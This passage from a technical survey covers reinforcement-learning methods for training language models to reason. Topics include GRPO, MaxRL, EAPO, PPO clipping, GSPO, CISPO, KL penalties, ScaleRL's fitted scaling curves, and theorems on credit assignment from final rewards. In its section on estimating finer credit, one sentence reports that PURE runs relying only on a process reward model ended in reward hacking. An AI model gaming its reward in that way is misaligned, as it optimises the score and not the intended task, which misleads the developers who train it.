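To see why, suppose a model tries to solve an equation by factoring, by using the quadratic formula or by guessing, and only guessing fails. The next table shows each method's probability after one policy-gradient step of size 1 on the scores the model computes these probabilities from.

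| Method | Before | After rewarding one factoring answer | After penalizing one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Formula | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

When a model has two correct methods for solving a problem, rewarding one makes the other less likely. Penalizing a guess spreads the probability it loses among the alternatives, with more going to those the model already favors.

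Success-only and failure-only training have the same objective, since raising the probability of a correct answer is the same as lowering the probability of a wrong one. Rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant, so the average updates are equal. The difference in the variety of answers must therefore come from noise in individual updates and from details such as updating several times on one batch. When every answer is correct, failure-only training stops, but success-only training continues to favor whichever correct answer happened to come up. This random drift can eliminate other correct answers.

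### Does training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

A model can improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@64, as in this case with two problems:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% | 73% |
| After training | 0.50 | 0 | 25% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems than their base models on one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 tries per problem. In another run, the share of training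 problems solved on one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell steadily.

The researchers concluded that training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Among the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 and the trained model for 23. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's answers beat its base model no matter how many answers were sampled per problem.

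Their evidence for a loss of coverage is stronger than their evidence for a ceiling on ability. They also argued that the base model already assigns high probability to the trained model's reasoning, but they tested this on only two problems. Pass@k also can't distinguish a new ability from one the base model already had but showed very rarely. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@256 of 2.5 percent, so it will usually look unsolvable. Even if the base model succeeds once in 250 attempts, raising that rate to one in two makes a large practical difference.

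Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. According to Cheng and colleagues, ProRL emphasized prolonged training, and BroRL, which sampled more answers per problem, got past plateaus that longer training alone had reached. *DAPO* reports that checking and backtracking were almost absent early in training and became common later, though this doesn't show that the base model could never produce them.

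The loss of coverage appears to depend on the training method. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO's pass@k again fell relative to the base model's at large k, but their method, MaxRL, improved on the base model's pass@k in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

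### Giving rare successes more weight

One way to protect coverage is to train on pass@k directly. Its gradient is the gradient of p, the probability that a single sample is correct, multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 64, this factor is about 18 at p = 0.02 and nearly zero at p = 0.5, so the model would stop learning from a problem long before it could solve it reliably.

MaxRL combines all values of k by maximizing log p, whose gradient is

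∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ · ∇pass@2 + ⅓ · ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. To include more, MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward where GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / mean(R)

If one of eight answers succeeds, it gets a credit of 7 and each failure gets −1. In GRPO, the success would get 2.65. With N answers per prompt, the average update covers the first N − 1 terms of the series, so sampling more answers changes the objective as well as reducing noise. The table shows how much weight each objective gives to a small gain in p.

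| Success rate p | Expected reward | GRPO, very large groups | MaxRL, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

Unlike GRPO, MaxRL gives extra weight only to hard problems. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's extra weight on easy problems contributes to its loss of coverage.

In the MaxRL paper's Qwen3 experiments, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on a single try. With repeated samples and a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answers, it was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. MaxRL can improve more slowly at first. When a 360-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30.

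The method assumes right-or-wrong rewards, and its heavy weight on rare successes makes verifier errors more harmful. The imperfect verifier from an earlier section rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 5 percent of wrong ones. On a problem with p = 0.02, about 73 percent of the answers it accepts would be wrong. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also gives rare correct answers more credit, in addition to using dynamic sampling, and would have the same problem.

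### Losing variety during training

During training, the policy usually concentrates its probability on fewer next tokens, so its entropy falls. *DAPO* calls this entropy collapse and reports that the answers in some groups become nearly identical. Such answers tend to receive the same reward, which gives GRPO no signal.

Progress often slows as entropy falls. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, RAFT++ improved much more slowly once its entropy had settled low. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, entropy fell sharply with success-only training, more gradually with GRPO and PPO, and stayed close to the base model's level with failure-only training. This order matches the methods' ranking at 256 tries on MATH.

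But entropy doesn't measure useful variety. In the equation example, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.84 whether training rewards factoring or penalizes guessing, but only the first update makes a working method rarer. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

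The most direct remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its token probabilities spread out. Cheng and colleagues found that it prevented collapse on easy problems but could make entropy and answer length grow out of control on hard ones. *DAPO* instead loosens the limit on how fast unlikely tokens can become more common, as the next section explains.

### Surprising successes and repeated failures

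In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) change the credit instead. They first tested what happens when a model restarts from a confident or an uncertain point in its own answer. For each of 20 mathematics problems, they took two correct and two wrong answers, found 32-token stretches with low and high entropy, and sampled 64 new endings from just before each stretch. The table shows how often the new endings were correct.

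| Model and original answer | From a confident point | From an uncertain point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, correct | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, correct | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% |

Successes that passed through an uncertain point were harder to repeat, while failures were harder to escape from a confident one. The researchers' method, EAPO, therefore gives more of a successful answer's credit to its uncertain tokens and more of a failed answer's penalty to its confident tokens. The entropy masks in an earlier section favor uncertain tokens in both cases. In the default setting, the largest weight in an answer is at most four times the smallest, and the weights average 1. If half the tokens are fully uncertain and half fully confident, the weights are:

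| Outcome | Uncertain tokens | Confident tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Failure | 0.4 | 1.6 |

EAPO's average effect depends on the problem's difficulty. When the model succeeds half the time, the weights for success and failure average 1 for both uncertain and confident tokens. The remaining offset cancels like a baseline, so the average update is roughly the same as GRPO's. When the model succeeds one time in ten, each success gets nine times the credit of a failure, so uncertain tokens have an average weight of 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.48, against 0.52 for confident ones. When it succeeds nine times in ten, these two weights swap. In effect, EAPO mostly reinforces exploration on hard problems and corrects confident mistakes on easy ones.

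With Qwen3-4B-Base, EAPO averaged 31.0 percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.5 percent for GRPO. Average pass@32 was 61.3 percent for EAPO and 50.4 percent for GRPO. Favoring uncertain tokens only in successes gave 26.7 percent accuracy, and favoring confident tokens only in failures gave 26.1 percent, so most of the gain required doing both. Favoring uncertain tokens in both successes and failures gave 25.4 percent.

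EAPO also raised coverage above the untrained model's. On AIME 2024, pass@32 was 43.3 percent before training, 33.3 percent after GRPO and 53.3 percent after EAPO, a gain of three problems over the untrained model. The benefit was smaller for models that had already learned to reason at length. EAPO's lead over GRPO in average accuracy was 7.2 points with Qwen3-8B-Base, 2.0 with the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and 1.0 with Olmo-3-7B-Think. EAPO kept entropy higher than GRPO did late in training, but two of the other methods ended with higher entropy and lower accuracy than EAPO.

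## How the update rule changes the result

The advantage sets the direction and strength of the push on each token's probability, and the update rule determines how much of that push reaches the model's parameters. Sampling answers takes a lot of compute, so developers usually take several training steps on each batch of answers. *DAPO* takes 16 steps per batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers, so the rest of the batch is slightly off-policy.

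### The probability ratio and PPO's clip

Training measures this change, token by token, with a probability ratio:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ)

Here π_old is the policy that generated the answer. A ratio of 1.1 means that the current policy is 10 percent more likely than π_old to generate the token. Multiplying each token's credit by its ratio corrects for the change in policy, because tokens that have become more likely would also appear more often in fresh samples. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) objects that this gives even more weight to rewarded tokens whose probability has already risen, which can become self-reinforcing.

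PPO limits this process by maximizing, for each token,

min( ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε = 0.2, a rewarded token has no gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a penalized token has none once its ratio falls below 0.8. The clip only stops further movement and never pushes a token back. At the first step on a new batch every ratio is 1, so the clip does nothing.

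The limit is relative to a token's current probability, so it is much tighter for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never hit the limit, which would be 1.08, but a token with a probability of 0.01 stops getting reinforcement at 0.012. If the rarer token earns positive credit in every batch and stops at the limit each time, it needs about 22 batches to reach 0.5.

*DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28, which cuts the 22 batches to 16. Before this change, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, so the clip was mostly restricting increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. The higher limit kept the policy's entropy up and raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 36 to 38 percent. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it could push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

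### One ratio per token or per answer

A token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for how likely the current policy is to reach the same prefix. Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in an answer would correct for both. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a tradeoff between the single-token ratio, which is biased but has low variance, and the full product, which is unbiased but has high variance. For example, a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000, while 0.99 on each gives 0.00004, so a few answers would dominate the batch.

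Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), from the Qwen team, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead:

s = (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T)^(1/T)

This gives 1.01 in the first case, regardless of the answer's length. GSPO applies the clip to this single number, so either all of an answer's tokens keep their gradient or none do. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a whole chain of reasoning as one unit.

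Increases and decreases in token probability largely cancel in GSPO's mean, so GSPO needs much narrower clipping limits than PPO. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got good results with limits of about 0.004 or 0.005. Weights that close to 1 barely change an answer's credit, so GSPO's effect must come mainly from which answers it drops. In an experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), removing the weights but keeping the clip left the learning curve almost unchanged.

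The Qwen team reports that GSPO is more stable than GRPO, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. But several of Khatri and colleagues' GSPO runs suddenly got worse partway through. An 8-billion-parameter model recovered when restarted from an earlier checkpoint, but a larger mixture-of-experts model did not.

### Keeping the tokens that PPO drops

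*MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced CISPO, which limits a token's weight without removing its gradient. Each token contributes

min(ρₜ, cap) · Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

and training treats the weight as a constant. A rewarded token with a ratio of 1.5 gets no gradient from PPO, but CISPO gives it a weight of 1.5. As *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains, the weight has no lower limit except zero, so a token that the current policy would hardly ever write has little influence.

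The drawback is that a rewarded token can keep becoming more likely for as long as training reuses the same batch. The exact cap seems to matter little in practice. Khatri and colleagues found no significant difference between caps of 4, 5 and 8.

### Averaging over long and short answers

GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a long answer gets less credit than one in a short answer. DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group. Dr. GRPO divides the summed update by a constant, such as the maximum answer length.

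The table compares them on two groups, each with one right answer (advantage +1) and one wrong answer (advantage −1). The numbers are credit per token, in millionths of a unit. The constant is 10,000 tokens.

| Averaging rule | Group 1: right, 1,000 tokens | Group 1: wrong, 9,000 tokens | Group 2: right, 1,000 tokens | Group 2: wrong, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer (GRPO) | 500 | −56 | 500 | −500 |
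| Per token in the group (*DAPO*) | 100 | −100 | 500 | −500 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | 50 | −50 | 50 | −50 |

Under GRPO's rule, making a wrong answer nine times as long cuts the penalty on each token to a ninth. Training therefore favors long wrong answers and short right ones. *DAPO*'s rule treats the answers within a group equally but gives less weight to tokens in groups with long answers. Only the constant matches the policy gradient, which simply adds up the tokens. (Its smaller numbers don't matter, because a higher learning rate makes up for them.)

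Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Many researchers had taken growing answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason, but this result suggests that part of the growth comes from GRPO's averaging rule. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divided by length, a flaw that PPO's formula does not have.

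*DAPO* changed GRPO's update rule partly because it penalized long, repetitive gibberish too weakly. The change raised AIME accuracy only from 41 to 42 percent, but the paper reports that it made training more stable.

### Stale answers

Large training systems often generate answers on one set of processors and update the model on another. Khatri and colleagues' standard setup used 64 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. They compared two ways to coordinate generation and training.

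One method samples a large batch of answers and splits it into eight updates, so by the last update the answers come from a policy that is seven updates old. Another, PipelineRL, sends new parameters to the sampling GPUs after every update, even if they are in the middle of generating an answer, so one answer can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Training pauses if it gets too many updates ahead of sampling.

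PipelineRL learned much faster with the same amount of computation because the hardware spent less time idle. Letting training get four or eight updates ahead worked equally well. The paper is inconsistent about whether PipelineRL also improves final performance. The main text describes the two methods' final performance as similar, but an appendix lists the choice between them among the few that change it.

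### When the sampling and training software disagree

Answers can be off-policy even when both sets of GPUs have identical parameters, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model round their calculations differently. Suppose the first gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the second gives it 0.0125. The ratio is 1.25 before any training, so PPO with a limit of 0.2 would ignore the token if it earned a reward.

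*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) compares several ways to handle such ratios. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, as CISPO does. Another method uses two ratios. One corrects for the sampling software, and the other, used for PPO's clip, compares the policy with a recent copy of itself in the training software. A third method accepts or rejects whole answers.

IcePop instead masks individual tokens whose ratio is outside a set range. Wei and colleagues used it with a range of 0.5 to 5 in their comparison of PPO and GRPO, and cited the open model INTELLECT-3 as an earlier example. The table shows the weight each rule gives a token's advantage.

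| Ratio | PPO, rewarded token | PPO, penalized token | Capped at 5 | IcePop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

PPO's basic rule doesn't cap the probability ratio for penalized tokens, so a token with a ratio of 10 gets ten times the usual penalty. Capping the ratio reduces the token's weight but keeps it in the update, which makes sense if the policy has really changed. Masking, which removes the token from the update, makes more sense if a software error probably caused the extreme ratio.

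Developers can also reduce the mismatch itself. *MiniMax-M1* traced much of it to the model's output layer and switched that layer to 32-bit numbers in both the sampling and the training software. When Khatri and colleagues added this fix to their basic recipe, its estimated accuracy limit rose from 52 to 61 percent.

### The KL penalty

PPO's clip limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but many small moves can still take it far from the original model. GRPO's original formula therefore includes a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. As Yang and colleagues write it out, the penalty for each token is β times

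r − log r − 1, where r = π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) / π(yₜ | sₜ)

The per-token KL estimate is zero when the policy and the reference model give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 for a token that the policy makes twice as likely as the reference model does, and 1.40 for one it makes ten times as likely. Its average over tokens sampled from the policy equals the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

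A strong KL penalty can prevent a model from learning to solve hard problems. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If the reference model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, the optimal policy solves it 13 percent of the time with β = 0.5 and 99.8 percent with β = 0.1.

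The penalty is useful when a learned reward model supplies the score, because the model may be unreliable on text unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that an answer check doesn't have this problem, so developers can drop the penalty and save the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *DAPO* drops it because long reasoning requires the policy to move far from where it started. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) also sets β to zero. But Khatri and colleagues note that ProRL kept the penalty to stabilize its prolonged training.

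### ScaleRL's fitted curves

Many of these comparisons come from short runs, where the method that learns fastest looks best even if it will level off early. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours trying to separate speed from final performance. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, measured its accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems, and fitted a curve to each run:

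R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computation used so far, and R₀ is the starting accuracy. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Two of their runs show that a run can improve more slowly but have a higher ceiling. On the fitted curves, the run with a batch size of 768 reached half its eventual gain at 2,542 GPU-hours (its C_mid), and the run with a batch size of 2,048 did so at 10,909. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the first run was at 79 percent of its eventual gain and the second was at 21 percent. But the first run's ceiling was 0.610 and the second's was 0.645, so the second should eventually score higher.

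A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

A good fit doesn't prove that a ceiling exists, though. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most runs end long before accuracy levels off. It compares the curve above with a simpler one that rises with the logarithm of computation and has no ceiling, and both fitted the data almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning.

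### Which choices raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of a basic GRPO-like recipe at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and switched the parts back one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Choice | Effect on the basic recipe | Effect of undoing it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of *DAPO*'s loss | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower learning |
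| 32-bit output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| Averaging over each prompt's tokens, not per answer | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Leaving groups without signal out of the average | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| PipelineRL | Faster learning, similar ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower learning |
| Normalizing advantages over the batch, not per prompt | Little difference | Similar ceiling |

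Permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90 percent of the time also raised the basic recipe's performance ceiling. Using a length penalty in place of ScaleRL's method of cutting off overlong reasoning did not help.

The two columns differ on which choices matter. One likely reason is that several changes fix the same instability, so removing one does little harm while the others remain. The basic recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 percent of answers were hitting the length limit. The ceilings from the short runs are also less certain, because the fits excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours and extrapolated from the rest.

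Some of CISPO's advantage may come from tuning. As *DAPO*'s upper clipping limit changed, its ceiling rose to a peak and then fell, whereas CISPO worked about equally well with every cap tested. CISPO is therefore easier to use, even if a carefully tuned *DAPO* can match its final accuracy. The 32-bit output layer also proved more useful than it appears in the second column, since it improved results on a larger mixture-of-experts model.

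Larger changes in scale had clearer effects on the ceiling:

| Run | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 |

With the total batch size fixed, sampling 8, 24 or 32 answers per problem instead of 16 gave ceilings between 0.585 and 0.595. Khatri and colleagues treat these as essentially the same as the standard run's.

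### Batch size and learning rate

Larger batches may have looked slow in those experiments partly because the learning rate was too low for them. A larger batch means fewer updates for the same number of answers, so each update usually needs to be bigger. Khatri and colleagues report only one learning rate and don't mention raising it for larger batches.

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on fixed hardware, taking one update per batch and raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The table shows what it took to reach about 77 percent on AIME problems.

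| Answers per update | Learning rate, relative to the first row | Answers needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 1.4 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 2.8 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 4 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

Larger batches saved time up to 8,192 answers per update, because GPUs generate answers more efficiently in bulk and the model still learned about as much from each one. Beyond that size, the model needed more answers to learn the same amount, which outweighed the gain in speed. Doubling the batch size without raising the learning rate was worse than not doubling it.

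The figures are rough because the researchers tested the model only occasionally. The run with 16,384 answers per update had already reached 79.6 percent when they recorded it as passing 77 percent, so it may have passed that target earlier.

The square-root rule works less well when training takes several updates per batch. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight updates per batch. Reaching 15 percent accuracy took 1.4 to 2.3 times as many answers in total with batches of 4,096 answers as with batches of 512, depending on the learning rate. They attribute this to the best direction changing throughout training, which makes a few long steps less effective than many short ones.

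In the same experiments, training without PPO's clip collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 answers with both batch sizes. The clip delayed the collapse by a factor of two with the smaller batch and four with the larger one, although it affected only about one token in 1,000. Widening the clip's limits sped up learning for a while but weakened this protection.

A constant learning rate can also make small-batch training unstable. In *Structure Over Scale*, training with a batch size of 64 collapsed immediately at a constant rate, and gradually lowering the rate prevented the collapse.

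## Does finer credit give better results?

The argument for finer credit has four premises:

1. A few steps decide whether an answer succeeds.
2. Equal credit adds noise from all the other steps.
3. That noise limits how well models learn in practice.
4. Developers can estimate finer credit without errors that cost more than the noise.

The evidence for the first premise is good, but each of the others holds only under certain conditions.

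### Do a few steps decide the outcome?

Most tokens can't matter much when the policy picks its usual choice. With rewards of 1 or 0, a token that had a probability of 0.99 can't have an advantage above 0.01, because advantage is measured against the average over the policy's choices, and that token makes up 99% of them. Wang and colleagues found that about half of a model's tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the policy gave its top choice a probability above 0.99.

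The best counterexample is a task in which every step must be right and no step is more important than the others in advance. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers 100 such steps, each correct with probability 0.99, so the whole chain succeeds 37 percent of the time.

Even here, a single step decides each failure. Suppose the first error comes at step 50. The 49 correct steps before it raise the chance of success from 0.37 to 0.60, or about 0.005 per step. The error has an advantage of −0.60, and every later step has an advantage of 0. The position of the error varies across failed answers, and the policy was often confident at that step. A 99/1 split has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, so a mask that keeps only high-entropy tokens would usually exclude the error.

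### How much noise does equal credit add?

Equal credit is noisier than exact advantages in the three-step example, but not in every problem. Suppose each of the 100 steps has its own parameter, and the chance of getting that step right is a logistic function of it. The answer also contains an irrelevant choice between two wordings, each with probability 0.5. The table compares the noise in one rollout, using the average reward of 0.37 as the baseline for equal credit.

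| Choice | Average push | Standard deviation, equal credit | Standard deviation, exact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, right or wrong | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Step 100, right or wrong | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| Wording | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

At step 100, exact advantages are noisier than equal credit because their updates are rarer and larger. They penalize an error there by 0.99 if the first 99 steps were right and by nothing otherwise, while equal credit penalizes it by 0.37 either way.

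Finer credit helps with choices like the wording, which equal credit shifts at random. Because a real model shares parameters between tokens, these random shifts also disturb the choices that matter. An irrelevant token that the policy writes with probability 0.999 adds much less noise, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The noise from equal credit therefore depends mainly on how many irrelevant choices the policy is still uncertain about, not on the length of the answer.

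### Does the noise limit learning?

The effects of batch size provide evidence that noise matters. Larger batches raised the fitted accuracy ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' work and closed the gap between GRPO and PPO on Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks.

The same results support the main objection to finer credit, that developers can reduce noise by sampling more answers. On this view, finer credit just saves rollouts. That matters more for an agent that spends hours in a sandbox than for a model that writes short solutions to school problems. Noise is also not the only obstacle, since no rule based on final rewards can help with a problem the policy never solves.

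### Are the estimates good enough?

The fourth premise is the weakest. VinePPO's estimates are right on average but require sampling many extra continuations. Bootstrapping from a critic takes less compute, but the critic's errors can give credit to the wrong step. Learned step scores can fail completely. Every PURE run that used only a process reward model ended in reward hacking.

When a critic serves only as a baseline, a sound step still gets blamed for a later mistake. Defenders of finer credit can argue that the critic's errors are harmless in this role, but separating the sound step from the mistake requires relying on an estimate of what would have happened after the sound step.

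Those estimates usually come from the same final rewards that equal credit uses, and rearranging those rewards can't add information. New information can come from step labels, reference solutions or fresh continuations. Several theorems address how much we can learn about individual steps from final rewards alone.

### When totals are nearly as good as step rewards

Jia and colleagues study learning from a fixed set of attempts, where the learner receives either a reward for every step or only the total. When only the total is available, their method estimates the step rewards by picking the reward function whose predicted totals best fit the observed ones. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use these estimates.

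Let J(π) be the true expected total reward of policy π and Ĵ(π) the expected total under the fitted rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, and M is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under π to its frequency in the data. If C is 10, no pair is more than ten times as frequent under π as in the data.

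The theorem's main assumptions are that one fixed policy produced all the attempts independently, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that C is not too large. The number of attempts needed to reach a given error is then proportional to H³ · C. Standard methods that use every step's reward also need data in proportion to C, so losing the step rewards increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in H. That factor can still be large, since H³ is 1,000 for ten steps.

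The result is surprising because a fitted reward function could get the total right while giving one step too much reward and another too little. Shared states limit such errors. Suppose two routes lead to the same state, and the solver can finish from there in two ways. If the predicted totals are right for all four combinations, both routes must have the same error, because either can come before the same finish. The fit may still move a fixed amount of reward from the routes to the finishes without changing any total.

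In language models, different routes don't normally lead to the same state, because the state is the whole prefix. Two answers that differ in one early word never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO, where coverage of states becomes coverage of whole answers. If a new policy makes each token of some answer 10 percent more likely than it was in the data, C is at least about 14,000 after 100 tokens and about 10⁴¹ after 1,000. The bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful unless many different texts can count as one state, such as "has chosen method A", and the rewards and later choices depend only on that state.

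### When totals hide the answer

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar positive result for a learner that collects its own data. Final rewards are enough if a single distribution over states and actions covers reasonably well everything the candidate policies do, and if the learner's candidate functions can represent the true rewards and values. The number of attempts then grows with H³ and with the measure of coverage.

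The learner has to estimate rewards and plan its exploration together. Chen and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with two candidate explanations of the same rewards:

| Explanation | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Action 2 gives a total of 0.39 under both explanations. A learner that settles on the false explanation estimates that action 1 would give only 0.38, so it keeps choosing action 2 and never observes that action 1 gives 0.40. A reward for the first step would have ruled out the false explanation immediately.

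The paper's negative result makes this problem exponentially worse, even with only two steps. The learner has to find a hidden direction v in a space of d dimensions. At the first step it picks a direction a, and its reward rises with the similarity between a and v. The second step's reward falls by the same amount, so the two cancel unless a is exactly v. For one version of the construction, the average rewards are:

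| Similarity to the hidden direction | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (the hidden direction) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

With step rewards, the learner can tell whether it is getting closer, as in a game of hot and cold, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly with d². With totals, the number of attempts grows exponentially with d, because every wrong guess looks the same and the number of possible directions grows exponentially.

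Most language-model training differs from this construction because a final answer check doesn't add up hidden rewards from earlier steps. Still, the construction shows that credit assignment can be hard even for a short answer if the final score leaves out the useful feedback.

### When an early step's effect fades

Emadi's lower bound concerns long chains. It asks how many final results a learner needs to tell whether a particular step was good or bad. The central assumption is that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier state, leaving at most a fraction η of it, where η is below 1. If k steps remain after the step in question, the number of results needed is at least proportional to

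1 / (η^k · Δ²)

where Δ² measures how different the two cases are immediately after the step. Solving for k gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which n results can still be enough:

k ≤ log(n · Δ²) / log(1/η), approximately

With a million results and Δ² = 0.1, the limit is about 110 steps when η = 0.9 and 32 when η = 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds fewer than seven steps in the first case and two in the second.

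As an example of fading, suppose a solution is either on or off track, and each step switches between the two with probability 0.05. This gives η = 0.81. Being on track 20 steps before the end raises the chance of success by 0.12 compared with being off track. At 50 steps before the end, the difference is only 0.005, and detecting it takes tens of thousands of results.

But a step whose effect has faded this much also has a tiny advantage. The learner can't judge it from final results because the step hardly changes them, so misjudging any one such step reduces the reward only slightly. The assumption doesn't hold for early choices that decide the outcome. In the three-step example, adding 1,000 routine steps at the end would not bring the success rates of A and B any closer together. The bound matters most when developers want sound reasoning for its own sake, because a false step can have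 almost no effect on the answer.

Emadi also argues that sampling more continuations has limited value. If the results of W continuations have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

W / (1 + (W − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. For ρ = 0.2, even 500 continuations are worth about five. This doesn't limit VinePPO's estimate for a given prefix, though. Continuations that a fixed policy samples independently from the same prefix have no correlation once the prefix is given, as Emadi also notes. The limit applies to conclusions about many prefixes drawn from only a few.

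Intermediate checks shorten the distance the signal has to travel. In a 200-step chain with a critical horizon of 110 steps, one check at the midpoint puts every step within 100 steps of a result, which is within the horizon. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout the chain, evenly spaced checks give the most help to the step that is hardest to judge.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

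The theorems use different conditions and ask about different kinds of step information.

| Result | Step information | Main condition | Conclusion about final results |
|---|---|---|---|
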